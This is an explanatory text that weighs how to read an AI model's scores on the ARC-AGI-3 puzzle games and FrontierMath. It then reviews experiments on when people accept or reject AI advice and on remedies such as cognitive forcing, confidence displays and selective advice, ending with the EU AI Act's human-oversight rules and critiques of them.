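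ARC-AGI-3 is the set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, says people can solve all of the games. It tested Astra with two harnesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines a harness as the code around a model that controls how the model is called, including what goes into its prompt. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

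| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone who compares Astra's 97.6 per cent in mathematics with its 62.7 per cent in the games may conclude that it can do the work of expert mathematicians but falls short of ordinary people at simple puzzles. That conclusion assumes that the Standard harness is a fair test. ARC Prize says it uses this harness because all companies' models face the same conditions, and because a truly general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

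The reading also treats 100 per cent as the ordinary human score, which holds Astra to the standard of an idealised person, as in anthropofabulation. The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on finishing, and ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of actions among people who completed a level. About half of those people needed more actions than that, and people who gave up don't count towards the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The comparison with Astra is rough, because OpenAI has an interest in a low human bar and Astra's scores come from a different set of games.

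The 99.9 per cent score supports a different reading, that Astra has also matched people at the games. This reading assumes that Astra's loss of its earlier reasoning is an incidental obstacle. The comparison with people favours this view, since nobody wiped the human players' memories between moves. OpenAI had made the same argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game afresh after each action because the harness discarded its reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

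TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness software for Astra's score, because Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's preferred set-up than with maximum effort in the standard one. But similar memory features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3 per cent, so the software can't explain Astra's score by itself. TNW has a stronger case against a popular comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8.

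A fairer test of the Standard harness would put people under the same constraint. Researchers could hand each game to a new person after every move, with only the earlier players' notes to go on. If people's scores also collapsed, the harness would be measuring how well players take notes. If people still did well, Astra's 62.7 per cent would be evidence of a real weakness.

The mathematics score is also hard to interpret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a post on earlier models, says that the company had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. That access can't explain the whole score. Epoch later removed seven Tier 4 problems, but even if all seven were among the 20 withheld from OpenAI, at least 13 withheld problems remained, and Astra missed no more than one. In the same update, Epoch corrected 12 other Tier 4 problems. An error in a problem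 can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, however capable the model is.

We also can't subtract one benchmark's score from the other's, because the mathematics score is a share of right answers, while the puzzle score compares numbers of actions. Together, the results support the narrower claim that Astra can do very well at both kinds of task, but that its success at the puzzles depends heavily on whether it keeps its earlier reasoning. A user would want to know this before giving it a long job in software that discards the reasoning. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

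Mathematicians have now given AI problems that no person has solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom helped select 68 important problems posed by Paul Erdős for Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. He roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of that calibre by August 2026. Korteling and colleagues complain that people keep redefining "real" intelligence as whatever only humans can do. A harder test doesn't have to redefine intelligence this way, as long as success on the easier test still counts.

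### Have human yardsticks misled forecasts?

Researchers who misread what models can do now may also misjudge what models will do next. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI: even an AI that solved a game might need many more actions than a person. But with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

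The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These errors fit the idea that experts overrate how special human abilities are, but they don't show that anthropocentrism is the cause. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for brute-force methods, so it may have generalised from the systems it knew. Experts may also underestimate how much money and computing power developers will use, or adjust their forecasts too slowly in any fast-moving field. Some may doubt that high test scores will lead to equally rapid progress in practical work, and benchmark results alone can't prove them wrong.

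Researchers could test whether anthropocentrism affects forecasts of AI progress by comparing forecasts for many tasks with how hard people find each one. Forecasters who project human difficulty onto machines should be too pessimistic about tasks that people find hard and too optimistic about tasks that people find easy. If they are equally pessimistic about both, a general tendency to underestimate progress would explain the errors better.

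## What reduces these errors?

If people follow a machine's advice less often, they will accept less of its wrong advice but also reject more of its right advice. A good remedy should therefore raise both RAIR, the share of the machine's useful corrections that people accept, and RSR, the share of their own right answers that they keep when the machine is wrong. Few trials report both figures, so for the rest we have to infer from other results whether people became better at judging the machine's advice or just more suspicious of it.

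### Making people think first

Hospitals and airlines use checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty decisions, and researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the same information.

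| Choice of ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right (calculated from the first two rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also used the AI less when it was right. The resulting five-point loss could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Most participants gave no answer before they saw the AI's, so the results can't be used to calculate RAIR and RSR.

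The three forcing designs worked about equally well. Participants found them more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, but these differences could be due to chance. Buçinca says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, that participants disliked the forcing designs. Another researcher quoted there expects that doctors and lawyers may put up with the extra effort but that ordinary users will abandon a product that makes them think harder. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so designers can't rely on popularity as a guide.

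Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right rose from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy such thinking, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest. The smaller rise could be due to chance.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes one experiment in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected short texts. Some participants saw only part of an explanation, which was meant to make them think about the rest. They over-relied on the AI less than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw a full one. Full explanations may have worked well here because people could check a proposed path or correction for themselves.

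In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some answered both kinds and some answered neither. Those asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those asked "what if" questions, but neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions. The group asked about assumptions was the most accurate in the raw scores but the least accurate after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although there is no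 sign that those questions improved their judgement.

Thinking for longer may also just replace one error with the other. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. They chose how long to take, so they may have spent longer on harder cases, which could explain both results. Showing advice only when people ask for it may help. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which requested advice misled people less than unrequested advice. In the film-trivia experiments, though, the AI's invented answers did harm whether or not people had asked for advice.

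### Showing how sure the machine is

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is one of the clearest tests of remedies for language models because it measured both kinds of reliance. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and counted the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice generated with GPT-4o. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

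One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves. The last two columns of the table show how many disagreements people would handle well if the AI were worth following in 50 or 80 per cent of them.

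| Advice on the logic questions | RAIR | RSR | Handled well if the AI is right in 50% | Handled well if the AI is right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

The RSR here is slightly broader than usual because it also counts disagreements in which the person and the AI were both wrong, so switching to the AI's answer would not have helped.

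Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the final answer both made people better at resisting wrong advice. But they also seemed to accept less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. If the AI had been right in most disagreements, they would have done better with plain advice. Highlighting can also mislead people, because a model can assign a low probability to a word when its reasoning is sound, or a high probability to the words of a false step.

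Only the reminder raised both figures. On two logic questions, it improved the ratio between how often people followed right and wrong advice, though the improvement was barely statistically significant. None of the remedies significantly improved this ratio on the jars. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears with every answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes similarly mixed results from earlier research, in which some ways of showing a language model's uncertainty helped people and others did not.

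People can learn to interpret a machine's stated confidence, even when it is too high or too low, if they get regular feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people moving dots for one second, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its stated confidence in that answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could judge the answer only by the stated confidence. After each of 50 rounds, they were told whether the AI had supposedly been right.

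An overconfident version of the AI was right only half the time when it claimed about 75 per cent confidence. Participants' accuracy in judging whether it was right rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 87 per cent in the last ten. They learned about as well with an underconfident AI. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right, participants' accuracy still rose, from 42 to 69 per cent, but 44 per cent of them failed to learn the pattern.

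Li and Steyvers describe a participant's belief with this formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, b is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the participant responds to changes in stated confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A typical participant therefore gave the AI a 65 per cent chance of being right when its stated confidence was 50 per cent, and an 83 per cent chance when it was 80 per cent.

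After each result, b and w change in proportion to how surprising the result was. Suppose the AI claims 80 per cent and is wrong. The surprise is 0 − 0.83, or −0.83. If the participant's learning rate is 0.2, b falls by 0.2 × 0.83, to 0.43. The drop in w is also multiplied by the log odds of the AI's claim, so w falls to 0.46. The next time the AI claims 80 per cent, the participant gives it a 75 per cent chance.

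This experiment made learning easier than it would be at work. Participants got feedback in every round. Without it, most people in an earlier experiment failed to notice that an AI was overconfident. The confidence figures were also so informative that a perfect observer could have been right in 97 per cent of the rounds. Participants had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's, so the experiment can't show what would happen to RAIR and RSR.

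Giving users an AI's reliability on each type of task could help them decide which tasks to give it. Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time on one type of task and 65 per cent on another, and the two are equally common. A user who is right 80 per cent of the time on both, and knows only that the AI averages 80 per cent, has no reason to prefer the AI's judgement or their own. With separate figures, the user can give the first type to the AI, keep the second and get 87.5 per cent right overall.

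In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. This suggests that users need performance figures for each type of task, but the experiment did not test whether such figures help. Figures alone may not be enough, because people in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues departed from the standard model even when they knew the AI's error rates. Users also can't tell from a figure for a whole type of task which answers are wrong, and the developer's task types may not match the differences that affect the AI's performance.

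### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

A system could try to withhold bad advice instead of asking people to spot it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system to do this for predictions about criminal defendants. They trained it on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognise when a risk algorithm was likely to be more accurate than a person. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants, estimating the chance that each defendant would break the terms of their release before trial. The system received each estimate and then either showed or withheld the algorithm's.

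The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error. An estimate of 30 per cent scores 0.91 (1 − 0.3²) if the person kept to the terms and 0.51 (1 − 0.7²) if they broke them.

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| After every estimate | 0.770 |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when the algorithm really was more accurate | 0.825 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 |

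Selective advice beat constant advice, although people saw it for only 37 per cent of the defendants. But the gain was small, and people with selective advice may still have scored lower than someone who answered "30 per cent" every time. About 30 per cent of the defendants in the full data broke their release terms, and if the rate was the same in the experiment, that fixed answer would have scored 0.79.

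Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. With it, they wrongly rated 23 per cent of the defendants who kept to the terms as likely to break them, compared with 38 per cent under constant advice. But they missed 51 per cent of those who broke the terms, compared with 42 per cent under constant advice. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to release someone who breaks the terms than to detain someone who would have kept to them. Better timing could raise the score further, up to a maximum of 0.825, but a system can't reach that maximum without knowing how each case will turn out.

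In medicine, withholding advice had a similar side effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested 259 clinicians on patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. The clinicians treated some patients without AI. For others, they saw either all of the AI's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The figures below cover the conditions for which the system identified the AI's prediction as potentially harmful, and nearly all of those predictions were wrong.

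| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed that the message did not mean the patient was healthy, but some may have taken it that way. Others may have focused on the conditions with visible predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a real system would more often hide the wrong ones or fail to hide the right ones.

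### Training, knowledge and accountability

If people can learn how a particular machine fails, training could show them its failures before anything is at stake. Li and Steyvers's participants improved by seeing dozens of right and wrong answers with feedback. But in the emissions task, people learned little from a few early errors that nobody pointed out. Warnings about automation errors helped students in the flight simulator resist wrong instructions, but not notice events that the aid missed.

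Learning how AI works can backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had added spelling and grammar mistakes to some of the assistant's suggestions and expected the second group to catch more of them. That group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much.

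The sample was small, and a pilot with eight people had the opposite result. The explanation may also not have helped with the task, because knowing how a language model predicts words doesn't help anyone spot a misspelling. A useful lesson would show users the kinds of errors they are likely to see and how to check for them.

Broader AI literacy has no clear benefit in these studies either. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy expected the AI to be more accurate before seeing it do anything. Among the clinicians, withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points for those who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only 2 points for those who had. Experience with these tools may have taught clinicians what a missing prediction means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians,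 and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups. These comparisons don't show what a literacy course would do, because the researchers did not assign people to one.

There is better evidence for accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the experiment looked at errors of relying too much on a machine, so it doesn't show whether accountable people also reject more right advice. By contrast, *Raising the Stakes* found that higher stakes did not significantly change RAIR or RSR, and if anything people seemed to follow wrong advice more. Someone who must justify a decision has to find reasons for it, whereas someone who only stands to lose more may look for safety in the machine's answer. An employer who wants careful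 checking should therefore ask staff to explain some of the decisions in which they followed the machine, as well as those in which they overruled it.

### Leaving the decision to a person or a machine

When people can't tell good advice from bad, the best remedy may be to stop combining their judgement with the machine's. Let M be the share of cases in which only the machine is right at first, and P the share in which only the person is. Leaving aside cases in which they agree or are both wrong, the two together beat the machine alone if

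RSR × P > (1 − RAIR) × M

The left side is the share of cases in which the person keeps a right answer despite the machine's mistake. The right side is the share in which the person rejects the machine's correction. The pair also beats the person alone if RAIR × M > (1 − RSR) × P.

The physicians in the dermatology study did not meet the first condition, because they kept 31 right answers but rejected 61 of the language model's corrections. As the model improves, P shrinks, so a person has to become more selective to remain useful. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people with no AI did best when the AI was wrong, so a firm that could identify those meals in advance should not have used the AI for them. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded that unless radiologists stop making the mistakes the study found, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist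 assisted by the AI.

Delegating a whole class of cases has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. A doctor who no longer reads routine scans gets less practice and may become worse at the difficult ones that remain. Bo and colleagues raise the same concern about students who let a language model do work they are supposed to learn from. If the machine later fails or the mix of patients changes, the hospital may also have nobody left who would notice. The hospital could have staff read a random sample of the delegated cases without seeing the machine's answers, which would preserve some skill and measure the machine's errors.

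Full delegation also changes who is responsible. When a person has to approve every output, an organisation can blame that person for a mistake they had little chance of catching. Without that person, the organisation will find it harder to deny that it chose to trust the machine. But someone harmed by a decision may have nobody to question unless the organisation lets them appeal to a person.

### What the EU AI Act requires

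The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and courts. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

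- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation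 matters because the pairs of students who shared a simulated cockpit made about as many errors as students flying alone.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that already fall under EU safety law.

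Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers over-reliance on AI but not the opposite error of rejecting correct output. It also doesn't set how many of a system's errors overseers must catch. A provider could warn users about automation bias and supply an override button without knowing whether either improves decisions.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people can't provide the oversight they require. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people are bad at this. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt and let governments and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

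Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors, as the child-protection hotline staff did, or decide better than the algorithm would, as the Dane County judge did. The hotline staff could draw on other information about each family, which suggests that oversight is most likely to succeed when people have such information. These cases show that people can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively, but they don't justify assuming that people can do so in a new setting.

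Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. A person can hear an objection, explain a decision or stop a system that has obviously broken down. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't require a person to approve every output, and nobody can do these things well with only seconds per case.

The AI Act doesn't depend on human oversight alone. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, achieve appropriate accuracy and tell deployers about the system's limits. Green's objection is most serious when an agency uses a human check to justify a system that would be unacceptable without one. Before launch, the agency could test the check by giving its staff a mixture of correct and deliberately wrong outputs and measuring how many of each they accept.
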